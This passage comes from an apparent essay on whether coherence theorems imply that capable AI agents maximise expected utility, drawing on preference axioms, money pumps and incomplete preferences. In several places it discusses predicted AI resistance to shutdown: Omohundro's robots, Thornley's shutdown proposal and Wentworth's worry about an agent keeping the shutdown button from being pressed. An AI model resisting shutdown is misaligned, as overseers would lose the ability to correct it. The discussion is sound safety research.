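Grace's three routes support the first condition but don't show how often it holds. The second would require agents to remove weaknesses that nobody is exploiting. Omohundro expects them to do this, but neither he nor Grace estimates the resources it would take. He comes closer to assuming the third and fourth conditions than to establishing them. His case for the fifth is good for an agent that expects many redesigns and unfamiliar situations, but weaker for one that changes little. Engineers could meet several of the conditions at once by building a system around a stated utility function, but the system would then have that function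 because they chose it, not because capable minds converge on having one.

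## The case that a utility function is only a description

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof starts with an agent's preferences and derives numbers from them. People often reverse this order when they explain behaviour, saying for example that an agent took a holiday in Rome because it had the higher utility. If the numbers only record what the agent prefers, they cannot also cause those preferences. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned against the reversal in *Games and Decisions* (1957), a textbook on game theory. They wrote that a person's preferences come before our numerical account of them, so we give A a higher utility than B because he prefers A, and should not say that he prefers A because its utility is higher.

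According to *Rationality in Economics*, economists came to see that no objective measure of utility could explain how consumers respond to changes in prices and wealth. They turned to subjective utility functions that nobody can observe, in which only the order of the numbers mattered. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, describes a common further step. If an agent's dispositions to choose from any range of goods meet certain formal conditions, some function gives a higher value to whatever she would choose than to the alternatives. Economists who take this step treat that function as her true utility function, so that her utilities are nothing more than a pattern in her choices.

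Such a function can still be useful for prediction. In the holiday example, one answer about Rome was enough to predict that the agent would enter the blue draw, and the prediction would have worked whatever was going on inside the agent. Similarly, a ray of light that passes from air into water follows the quickest path between its endpoints, so one can calculate the bend, although nothing in the light compares paths.

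The utility function that fits an agent's choices can even be the opposite of one it stores. Suppose a programmer writes a formula that gives better chess positions higher scores, but mistakenly tells the program to move to the position with the lowest score. The program will lose consistently, and its choices will fit a utility function that ranks positions in the reverse order of the stored formula.

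### A function that exists and a function an agent has

If an agent's preferences obey the axioms, a utility function for them exists in the same sense that a smooth curve exists through any ten points on a graph. That does not show that the agent uses the function to make choices. Expectations about how the agent will behave in new situations need evidence about how it works.

An observer can describe a chess program that beats every human player as a general problem-solver whose goal is to win at chess. Its engineers may have built it that way, with a planner that could pursue many goals and a component that directs it towards chess. Or they may have written code that handles chess positions and nothing else. Both programs could play the same games. But if a fault alters the general planner's goal component, the program may apply its skills to some other end. A fault in the specialised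 program can make it play badly or crash, but can't redirect it to another goal, because it has no goal component.

Anyone who hopes to make a system safe by correcting its utility function needs that function to be a component of the system, not merely a description that fits its behaviour. Conversely, a system that behaves erratically may well contain an explicit utility function, because the function might reward variety or cause the system to revise its lesser aims from time to time.

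Behaviour that looks purposeful can come from a fixed routine. Some *Sphex* wasps drag a paralysed insect to the opening of their nest, inspect the inside, and then come out to fetch it. If an experimenter moves the insect a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the opening and inspects the nest again. Experimenters can repeat this several times, and by some accounts endlessly. An observer who had watched only undisturbed wasps might have credited them with a utility function that assigns high utility to well-fed offspring, and so wrongly predicted that a wasp that had just inspected its nest would take the moved insect straight in.

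Natural selection can improve routines like these without adding anything that scores outcomes. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of replicators, each with a random set of reflexes for changing its surroundings. Some replicators will turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Selection will tend to remove these replicators because they waste effort. The survivors' reflexes will fit together better, and an observer may be able to describe them with a utility function, but they will still be reflexes.

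### Any behaviour maximises something

One could change the utility function to keep the hypothesis that the wasp maximises utility. Perhaps the wasp values having inspected its nest after every drag. This fits the experiment, but a similar change would have fitted any other result. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned this observation into a general objection to coherence arguments.

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* summarises such theorems as showing, broadly, that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent overall ranking must be following a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky concluded that an advanced AI would look to us as if it had a utility function. Shah replied to claims like these that the same is true of everything, if an outcome can be a whole history of the world.

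A robot that only twitches can be described as maximising a utility function. Suppose it runs for three seconds, and in each second its motor can either twitch (T) or stay still (S). There are eight possible histories, from TTT to SSS. If TTT has a utility of 1 and the other seven have a utility of 0, the robot maximises this function by producing TTT. A robot that never moves maximises a function that gives 1 to SSS, and one that twitches only in the middle second maximises a function that gives 1 to STS. Each of the eight behaviours is the best one according to some function, so learning that a robot maximises some utility function over histories doesn't help us predict which of the eight it will produce.

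The same construction works for any agent that follows a rule, however complicated, for choosing an action in the light of everything that has happened so far. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent always acts as its rule dictates, and define

u(h) = 1 if the history h is in H, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The expected utility of a way of behaving is then the probability that it produces a history in H. An agent that follows its rule is certain to produce one, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. Chance events in the world make no difference, since H includes a history for every way they might turn out. Ranking lotteries by this function also obeys all four axioms, because ranking by expected utility always does. Even if a random number generator drives the motor, an observer can wait until the robot has finished and assign a utility of 1 to whatever it did, including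 breaking down after two seconds.

This function is very different from a goal of twitching as often as possible. A robot with that goal might skip a twitch now to charge its battery, guard its power supply, or resist anyone who tried to turn it off. These are the kinds of behaviour Omohundro predicted. The robot that merely twitches does none of these things, and the constructed function gives no reason to expect them, because it assigns 0 to any history in which the robot pauses to recharge.

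The theorem gives us no predictions here because its axioms concern how an agent's preferences fit together across many possible choices. When we watch the robot, we see only one history, and we can always construct a ranking that puts that history first. Continuity and independence would constrain the robot's preferences between lotteries, but it does not seem to have such preferences. For the same reason, no trade would leave it worse off by its own standards, so nobody can run a money pump on it. Grace answers the charge of triviality by saying that a program's actual preferences determine what counts as a loss, but this answer applies to systems that have preferences apart from the function an observer fits to them.

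Shah still thinks people will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, and he does not conclude that advanced AI will be harmless. He argues that this expectation of goal-directed systems rests on facts about the builders and their methods, which the theorem cannot replace.

### Histories, snapshots and the traveller who goes in circles

Much therefore depends on what we count as an outcome. Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001), in *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, distinguish assigning numbers to a set of entities from the interpretation that connects those entities to an agent's observable choices. The theorem covers only the assignment. Someone who applies it to a robot or a person has to supply the interpretation, and different interpretations lead to different verdicts on the same behaviour.

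*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Richard Ngo, 2019) compares two definitions of coherence. The first is obedience to the axioms, a property of an agent's preferences at one moment, including preferences about choices it will never face. Yudkowsky's argument concerns what an agent is seen to do over time, so it requires a second definition. Ngo's test case is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

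If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller who paid $150 for a round trip from San Francisco has done nothing inconsistent, and may simply value histories that contain a round trip. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at an instant, an agent gives each state a fixed value, adds the expected value of the best course of action from there, and chooses whatever leads to the highest total. The trip then looks like a mistake, provided that the traveller could have stayed in San Francisco, because it paid to return to the state it started in.

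Yudkowsky uses a trip like this as an example of incoherence, so he cannot have meant preferences over whole histories. But Ngo found no theorem that requires an agent to value only snapshots, and he thought this requirement would exclude ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. No snapshot can show whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. Many moral rules also concern what a person does along the way, not just how things stand at the end.

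Snapshots raise another difficulty, because the traveller never comes back to quite the same state. It is older and has new memories. If the San Francisco it left and the San Francisco it returns to are different outcomes, then its preferences do not form a circle, and no sequence of choices could show that they do. People usually ignore such details, but the axioms do not specify which ones to ignore. For example, if a man turns down an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think he has changed his mind, even though he now remembers refusing the first offer.

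Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead discuss how goal-directed an agent is, which is more openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the broad argument. The example of the book still holds, because it depends only on people caring about how things happen as well as how they end up.

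### A theorem about final states

The best reply to the charge of triviality is to accept that an unrestricted utility function can fit any behavior, and then to restrict the function. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) consider an agent that sees the complete state of the world at each step. The agent follows a policy, a rule that selects an action for each state and time. The state and action together determine the next state, with no element of chance. Only the state at a fixed final time has value.

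Suppose a robot lives in a house with a kitchen, a study and a garden. Once an hour it can stay where it is or go to either of the other two places, and only its location at noon has value. The table shows the last choice of two robots, one that never moves and one that differs from it in a single case.

| Place at 11 o'clock | Robot that never moves | Robot that avoids the garden |
|---|---|---|
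| Kitchen | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| Study | Study | Study |
| Garden | Garden | Kitchen |

Let u(K), u(S) and u(G) be the values of ending in the kitchen, study and garden. When the robot that never moves is in the kitchen, it stays there, though it could go to the study or the garden. If its policy is the best one available, u(K) must be at least as high as u(S) and u(G). The same reasoning applies in the study and the garden, so a utility function over final places fits this robot only if all three values are equal. Such a function would fit any policy.

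By contrast, the choices of the robot that avoids the garden require u(K) and u(S) to be equal and at least as high as u(G), so we can set u(K) = u(S) = 1 and u(G) = 0. Its moves before 11 o'clock make no difference, because it can reach the kitchen from anywhere.

In a larger world, early moves can close off later ones, and we have to work backwards from the end. Write V(s, t) for the best final value that the agent can still reach from state s at time t. Then

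V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach next.

Suppose that a policy moves to state A when B is also available and, at the same time of day but from a different starting point, moves to B when A is also available. If the policy is the best possible, A and B must have the same V, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. These equalities can form chains, since if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if such chains connect all the final states, only the indifferent function fits the policy, and that otherwise some function that is not indifferent fits.

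This result does not depend on a trader or a money pump. It also holds approximately when there are small errors, since a nearly optimal policy leads to nearly equal values. But it fails if the earlier states have value too, because we could then make the policy of the robot that never moves optimal by rewarding it for every hour it stays put. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Placing charges in the right positions can produce any field, but only certain fields are possible in a region with no charges. Similarly, the claim that an agent maximises utility rules out some behaviour when the agent acts now for a distant goal and values nothing in between for its own sake.

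The twitching robot fits a function that rewards each twitch as it happens, so it need not be pursuing any distant goal. An agent that makes and carries out plans over many years must choose actions that serve a later state, which restricts its behaviour much more. The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes the agent is never uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell say that their proof fails if the agent cannot see the whole state, and they do not derive the agent's probabilities along with its values.

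The theorem also loses its content, with its assumptions unchanged, if the state of the world records how the agent got there. In the LessWrong discussion of *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a participant described a visitor who goes to prize room A after entering by the front door and to prize room B after entering by the side door. If both rooms can be reached from either door, and only the final room matters, A and B must be equally good. If the state also records which door the visitor used, there are four final states. Paths through the house then never merge, so the visitor never faces the same choice twice, and we can give the highest values to the two final states the visitor reaches.

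A participant in the discussion raised a more general form of this worry. The path an agent takes will make some difference to the final state, so many preferences about paths can be restated as preferences about final states. Someone else answered that different paths in the real world do lead to the same final state, as far as anyone can measure. An agent that cares only about what a ledger records in 2050 could do as it liked for 25 years and then falsify the ledger. If nobody could alter the ledger, it would be more accurate to say that the agent cares about the history itself. This seems a reasonable way to distinguish the two kinds of preference, but it requires judging which differences between states are real, and Ngo said we could not get that judgement from the axioms.

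Defenders of the theorem still have to show that capable agents will value the right kind of outcome. A critic in the discussion accepted that maximisers of a suitably restricted utility would be alarming, but asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to be one. One defender replied that developers will train systems to use resources efficiently because people care about those resources. The critic thought it a large step from preferring more of a resource to maximising it.

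Training gives the defender some support. If a training process scores systems by their later results, it will tend to weed out those that run in circles, even if we can invent a utility function over histories that fits their behaviour. But training tests systems only in the situations it contains. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, points out that a system trained to earn a numerical reward often does not come to treat that reward as its goal, especially when it later works in a different environment. Good scores in training are therefore evidence that a system's behaviour serves certain outcomes there, but weaker evidence about what it will pursue elsewhere.

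Even a complete record of behaviour may leave the goal uncertain, because choices depend on beliefs as well as values. A drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway might have a faulty map and the goal of reaching a customer, or an accurate map and the goal of blocking traffic. Levine reports that, without further assumptions, no one can recover both an agent's goal and its beliefs about the world from its behaviour, even in principle.

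### What exact calculation would cost

An agent with an explicit utility function would still have to work out which actions maximize it. Levine calls the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. An ideal agent updates its beliefs exactly on every observation, then finds the best policy by considering every course that events could take. The computation needed for both tasks grows explosively with the size of the problem.

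Suppose a robot receives one yes-or-no reading each second and then chooses between two actions. After a minute it could have received any of 2⁶⁰ sequences of readings, which is more than a billion billion. If the best action may depend on everything the robot has observed, an ideal plan needs an entry for each sequence. A computer that filled in a billion entries a second would take more than 36 years to finish those for the sixtieth second alone. Exact beliefs are no easier to compute. If a hundred yes-or-no facts describe the robot's surroundings, there are about 10³⁰ possible states, and the ordinary formula for updating their probabilities includes a sum over all of them. In a small problem like the three-room house, the robot avoids these calculations because it sees everything that matters and can ignore its past, but an agent in a city or a market cannot.

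Any agent with limited time must therefore use a method that requires less calculation, such as following a rule. A person who leaves the building whenever the fire alarm rings will waste some time on false alarms, but will do better in a fire than someone who stays to estimate probabilities. Calculating the ideal amount of calculation first doesn't solve the problem, since that also takes time. Habits and learned shortcuts work because they store the results of past experience in a form the agent can use at once.

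Levine also describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience that replaces some of the planning. In this theory, the agent keeps an approximate belief, chosen from a limited family that it can handle, and its goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. An animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and acts to get warm. The agent also directly values observations that will teach it something. A classical maximiser values information only because its plans show how the information will help later, so valuing it directly spares the agent some of that planning.

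*Contra “Strong Coherence”* applies a similar idea to goals. It suggests, as low-confidence speculation, that the values of real intelligent systems influence their decisions in particular contexts. On this account, a person's concern for punctuality may affect how she plans a working day but not a holiday, so a single fixed utility function over states would predict her behavior poorly.

The amount of calculation required is a strong argument against exact maximisation, but a weaker one against explicit utility functions. A traditional chess program cannot examine every continuation of a game, so it looks some moves ahead and applies a scoring formula to the positions it finds there. It uses this explicit formula at every move, though it is rarely guaranteed to find the best one. The limited memory discussed earlier favours a compact function, because the agent doesn't have to store billions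 of separate choices, while limited time favours stored habits, because the agent doesn't have to work out each choice afresh. A capable agent might well use a rough score for unfamiliar decisions and habits for the rest.

### Goals without an explicit function

An agent may pursue a goal effectively with no component that scores outcomes. Levine suggests a way to tell how robust that pursuit is, with a thermostat as the example. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will make a cold room colder. It keeps the room warm only as long as the machinery around it stays the same. The *Sphex* wasp fails in much the same way when an experimenter moves its prey. An agent that kept succeeding after many such changes would need some way to track what causes what.

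Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a version of this last claim, which Levine explains. They consider an agent with a known utility function that makes a decision in some environment. Experimenters can change the environment in many specific ways, and they tell the agent what they have changed each time. If the agent does nearly as well as possible after every change, then in almost all such problems its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of the causes that affect its utility. The theorem does not show whether the agent stores such a model, or in what form. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, it lets us describe the agent based on what it would do.

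A system without an explicit utility function may therefore still pursue goals and be hard to control. Omohundro's chess robot might resist being turned off because a stored function gives a low score to futures in which it plays no more chess. Or it might resist because training has given it many separate routines that each keep a game going, in which case its engineers would have no single number to change.

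## The case that capable agents need not obey the axioms

If an agent's preferences violate any of the four axioms, no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can fully represent those preferences. Most of the recent dispute is about completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two lotteries.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern granted that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. They thought a theory could do without completeness, the axiom that rules out such cases, and that it would give utilities with several dimensions, but they did not work it out. The mathematician Robert Aumann took up the problem in 1962. He thought the other axioms were also inaccurate as descriptions of people, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for ideal choosers.

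Aumann showed that a weaker kind of utility function can exist without completeness. If the agent prefers p to q, the function gives p the higher expected utility, but the reverse need not hold. An agent that maximised this function would never choose something it liked less than an available alternative. But the function also ranks options the agent does not rank, and other functions that rank them differently would serve equally well. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls the completeness axiom "normatively dubious" and argues that without it, a person may reasonably respond to how the options are described.

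### Telling a gap from indifference

Suppose again that a woman has job offers from a hospital in Leeds and a school in Cork. If she has to choose, she will take one, and on another day she might have taken the other. Her choices would look the same whether she found the offers equally good or could not compare them.

To find out which, we can raise the Leeds salary by £500. If she was indifferent, she will now choose Leeds. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap, a pair of options where an agent neither prefers one to the other nor is exactly indifferent between them. She must prefer Leeds with the extra £500 to Leeds without it, or the test might show only that she ignores small sums.

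We cannot represent a gap by giving both options the same utility. Leeds would need the same utility as Cork, and Cork the same utility as Leeds with £500 more. The two Leeds offers would then have equal utility, even though she prefers the better-paid one. Groups can have gaps too. A hiring panel that acts only when it is unanimous has a gap wherever its members disagree.

A set of utility functions can represent such preferences. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees:

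p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in the set.

In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) derived a similar set by dropping completeness from a theory in which agents also supply their own probabilities, so the set's members reflect beliefs as well as values.

Suppose the applicant has two functions, one for her career and one for being near her family, and each extra £500 adds 1 to both.

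| | Leeds | Leeds, £500 more | Leeds, £500 less | Cork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 10 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Family | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Both functions rank higher pay above lower pay, but they rank Leeds and Cork in opposite orders. If Leeds offered £3,000 more, it would score 16 for career and 10 for family, and both functions would rank it above Cork. If it offered £3,000 less, both would rank Cork higher. The two rankings differ at every Leeds salary between £2,000 below the original offer and £2,500 above it.

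Gaps in preferences make gambles harder to assess. Suppose an agency tosses a coin to decide which offer goes into a white envelope and which into a brown one, then adds £500 to the white. However the coin fell, the applicant has no preference between the two envelopes' contents. One principle therefore permits her to take the brown envelope, but another requires her to take the white, because it gives her the same chances of Leeds and Cork with £500 more in each case. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the second principle. Using the set of utility functions leads to the same choice, since the white envelope has the higher expected utility for both career (9 against 8) and family (7.5 against 6.5).

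### A money pump for gaps

The applicant holds the Leeds job (A). A recruiter offers to exchange it for the Cork job (B), and she agrees, since she does not prefer A to B. He then offers to exchange B for the Leeds job at £500 less (A-minus). She has a gap here as well, so she may agree again, and she ends up in her original job on a lower salary. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this kind of money pump in 1997.

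In the cyclic money pump, the agent prefers each trade to refusing it. Here the applicant could refuse either trade without going against any preference, so the pump works only if she happens to accept both. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that she can protect herself by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, this rule requires her to refuse A-minus and keep B. Doing so goes against none of her preferences, because she does not prefer A-minus to B.

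Thornley shows that the rule will never make her take something she likes less than another available option, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. If she likes Y less than X, the rule tells her to take Z. This would go against her preferences only if she liked Z less than Y. But then, by transitivity, she would also like Z less than X. She would have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, and would have kept X.

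If the trades surprise her, she may still end up with less than she could have had. Thornley attributes that loss to her ignorance, since an agent with complete preferences can also lose out when surprised.

### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must be liable to pursue dominated strategies if they can't be represented as maximising expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to a utility function, but neither is about losses. Dutch book arguments, such as Yudkowsky's example of weights for heads and tails that add up to more than one, do concern losses, but they constrain degrees of belief, not preferences.

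Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences over actions in each set of circumstances. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley objects that Omohundro overlooked completeness by assuming that any preferences without cycles must rank every option.

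Critics replied that theorems always have conditions, and that English summaries often leave some out. One offered a small theorem of his own. It assumes that an agent has a price for moving between any two situations, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to move, and that the prices on a round trip never add up to more than zero. If the agent would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must then demand payment to move from C back to A. Otherwise the round trip would be a money pump.

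Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only circular preferences. One critic agreed that completeness comes from the assumption that the agent has a price for every pair. Another preferred to use "coherence theorem" for any result that connects avoiding some kind of self-defeat with some kind of consistency. Such theorems exist, but they do not show that an agent without complete preferences must lose anything. Both sides can therefore accept that completeness needs its own defence, which matters more than the dispute over the name.

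### Choosing in the light of the past

Thornley's rule makes choices depend on the past. Two applicants with the same preferences might both hold the Cork job and receive an offer of the Leeds job at £500 below full pay. If one of them earlier turned down Leeds at full pay, she must refuse, while the other, who never had that offer, may accept. On a common view of rationality, this difference is a mistake, because a choice should depend only on what the agent can still bring about.

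In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson claims that there are compelling money-pump arguments that rationality requires the axioms of completeness, transitivity and independence. His arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so his case depends heavily on the argument for completeness. That argument shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose something it values without ever acting against its preferences, if it ignores the options it has turned down. If rationality permits an agent to take those options into account, the argument does not show that incomplete preferences are irrational.

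*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar objection to the cyclic pump. An agent that accepts each trade in turn behaves as if every choice were its last, but an agent that considered the whole series could plan to avoid the loss.

Gustafsson's conclusion is also about what rationality requires, which isn't enough to predict how machines will behave. An engineer could easily give a program a log of the options it has turned down. But the agent would have to keep the log through every redesign and pass it on to any copy that takes over its work, while an agent with complete preferences doesn't need one.

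### Whether an agent would gain by closing its gaps

Even if gaps in an agent's preferences need not cause losses, they might cause it to miss gains. Wentworth and Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) with the example of two people who have to share a pizza and can each veto exchanging it for another.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
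| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. These vetoes block the route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni, which would leave both of them better off.

Suppose that over many evenings John and David have 20 chances to change mushroom for anchovy and 60 chances to change anchovy for pepperoni, with at most one offer an evening. If both gave up their vetoes, David would gain 2 on each of 20 evenings and lose 1 on each of 60, a net loss of 20. So they randomise: John always allows the change from mushroom to anchovy, and David allows the change from anchovy to pepperoni with a probability of one third. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy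 pizzas become pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, so in effect 20 mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni, and each man gains 20.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has an incentive to complete its preferences, by contract or by changing itself, but they do not claim a rigorous proof. Their traders ignore the future when they exchange pizzas but think ahead when they sign the contract. The traders also need the same beliefs about which offers will arrive, or they may find no probabilities that suit them both. A gap may also arise because a single agent has too little information or computing power to compare its options, rather than because two parties have vetoes.

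Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which turns Thornley's rule into a general method of choice. The agent considers every available plan and discards any that is worse than another. If several plans remain, it picks one that is not worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids foreseeable losses and does not pass up foreseeable gains, even when chance events intervene. The result holds for agents that work backwards from predictions of their own later choices. It also holds for agents that plan afresh at every step, provided that an event's probability does not depend on what they plan to do after it.

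The two arguments are compatible because they concern different agents. David and John refuse every exchange across a gap. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, so it would discard the plan of always refusing if another plan were better for both men. It can get that gain without first ranking anchovy against mushroom.

The method might still make the agent act as if its preferences had no gaps. Once the applicant has turned down Leeds at full pay, she always refuses it at £500 less, as if she preferred Cork. Petersen proves that new options can have this effect only to a limited extent. One result guarantees that some choices always remain open, but it assumes that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The applicant does not meet this condition, because she can compare Leeds at £3,000 more with both Cork and the original Leeds offer, but cannot compare those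 two with each other. The guarantee applies to an agent that ranks options within separate categories and never across them, however large the difference.

Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. This has a mathematical basis. If an agent has finitely many utility functions and can choose among finitely many plans or randomise between them, any plan that no other beats is the best one according to some weighted average of the functions. The applicant's choice of Leeds fits any average that gives her career more than five ninths of the weight, and a choice of Cork fits any average that gives it less.

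An observer can therefore fit a utility function to the plan she adopted, and the function will combine things she cares about. But her preferences did not determine the weights beforehand, and she might choose differently if she started again. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice doesn't show that it preferred hay.

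The question matters for Thornley's proposal to make AI agents that do not resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences would resist or seek shutdown unless it were exactly indifferent, and a small change in what it could gain would end that indifference. A gap in an agent's preferences would survive small changes. Wentworth worries that an agent might arbitrarily adopt a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then act to keep the button from being pressed. It would then be resisting shutdown, even though it could have chosen another plan.

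### Why avoiding exploitation may not be worth the cost

Bales accepts more of the money-pump arguments than Thornley does. He grants that they exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but says nobody has found one for continuity. He also doubts that a highly capable system would make itself immune to every money pump.

A vulnerability does no harm unless someone exploits it, and to do that a trader would have to know the system's preferences and control the goods it wants. Most exploitation works by other means, such as fraud, threats or better information about a market. Obeying every axiom would not protect a system from any of these, so it might do better to use its resources to learn finance than to make its preferences satisfy the axioms.

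Bales points out that successful organisations tolerate inconsistency. Suppose three directors rank projects X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies decide by majority vote despite strong competition, which suggests that such inconsistency poses little danger or that voting has advantages that outweigh the danger. Greater intelligence may make the axioms harder to satisfy, since an agent that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to reconcile. Bales cites an observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do.

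Repairing inconsistent preferences can lead to choices that are worse by the original preferences. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and designs a successor that ranks them A, B, C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though its designer prefers C. This weighs against Omohundro's expectation that a system examining itself would remove every weakness it found.

Bales thinks several weaker arguments still support using expected utility to predict the behaviour of advanced AI. One could drop continuity and use a theory that needs fewer axioms, or keep continuity as an explicit simplifying assumption. One could also argue that pressure to avoid exploitation moves systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, but not all the way, and mainly in situations that they meet often and where someone is likely to exploit them.

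To yield predictions, such an argument would also need evidence about what these systems value, perhaps from how engineers train them. Bales recommends using expected utility alongside other models. He weighs the advantages and disadvantages of obeying the axioms using examples rather than measurements, which leaves open how far the pressure would push a particular system toward obeying them. His argument does show that even if capable agents avoid waste, it doesn't follow that they obey the axioms, because obeying them can itself be wasteful.

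### Strict priorities

An agent that puts one goal absolutely ahead of another violates continuity. If it puts avoiding disaster ahead of keeping money, it will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion, or any smaller risk. This is the nearest thing to a money pump for such an agent, but it is not a certain loss, because the agent gets a reduction in risk that it values, even if the trade looks foolish.

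Such an agent can still plan. Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to agents that act step by step and use a lower goal only to break ties on a higher one. They prove that if the world has finitely many states and later rewards count for less, there is a single rule, assigning one action to each state, that is best from every starting point. The same is true for an agent that assigns one number to each outcome, so the existence of such a rule does not depend on continuity.

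They contrast this with setting a limit on risk. Suppose a robot must keep its risk of disaster at or below 1 per cent. A safe route earns 4, and a route with a 2 per cent risk earns 10. The robot does best by choosing between them with equal probability, which brings the risk to exactly 1 per cent and earns 7 on average. This mixture is better than the safe route, which earns less, and the risky route, which exceeds the limit. Under independence a mixture cannot be better than both of its parts, so a limit on risk violates independence as well as continuity.

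Strict priority is less practical than the proofs suggest, because lower goals matter only when higher ones tie exactly, and exact ties are rare. A delivery robot that put safety absolutely first would accept a ten-hour detour to reduce its risk of a crash by one part in a trillion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such priorities suit only goals that cannot be traded against each other, which may be uncommon. Their results still show that a capable planner could violate continuity, but they give no reason to expect that most will.

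### Risk and sticking to a plan

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives up independence. It allows an agent to care about how a gamble spreads its outcomes as well as about their average utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one,

value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)).

The function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, and the value of a gamble equals the average result of playing it twice and keeping the worse result.

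Suppose a cautious agent of this kind can have a prize with utility 10 for certain, or toss a coin for a prize with utility 30 or nothing. The toss is worth r(0.5) × 30 = 7.5, so the agent takes the certain prize. Now suppose another coin toss comes before the choice. On heads the agent gets the prize with utility 30, and on tails it faces the original choice.

| Plan for tails | Chance of 30 | Otherwise | Value |
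|---|---|---|---|
| Take the certain prize | 0.5 | 10 | 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 15 |
| Toss for 30 or nothing | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 × 30 = 16.875 |

Before the coin lands, the agent prefers the plan to gamble if it lands tails. Once it lands tails, the agent prefers the certain prize. This violates independence, because both plans include the same chance of winning 30 outright, which should not affect how they compare. It also exposes the agent to a money pump like Yudkowsky's switch, in which the agent pays one fee before the toss and another after it.

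The agent can defend itself by choosing the plan it likes best at the start and sticking to it. It gambles if the coin lands tails and never pays the second fee. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in 1990. Petersen observes that AI alignment researchers discuss an informal version called "updatelessness".

Critics can reply that when tails comes up, the agent has to follow its earlier plan instead of taking an option it now prefers. This is a serious problem for a theory of rational preference, but it may be a small one for a machine that can store a plan and carry it out. An agent that foresees its change of mind could also rewrite the part of itself that will make the later choice. Omohundro expects self-modification to bring systems closer to expected utility, but here it would help an agent keep preferences that violate independence.

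Planning over a long period would, however, make the agent's caution harder to see. Suppose it has 100 separate choices between a certain 10 and a toss for 30 or nothing, and the utilities add up. The certain prizes total 1,000, while the tosses average 1,500 and rarely come to less than 1,000. If the agent evaluates the tosses as a single plan, it values them at about 1,415, so it gambles every time. Over many small, independent risks it would behave much like an expected-utility maximiser, and its caution would show mainly when it faced a few large risks.

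### An ideal agent with imprecise probabilities

An agent may also lack definite probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, using AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the reward with a wide class of utility functions over the agent's whole history.

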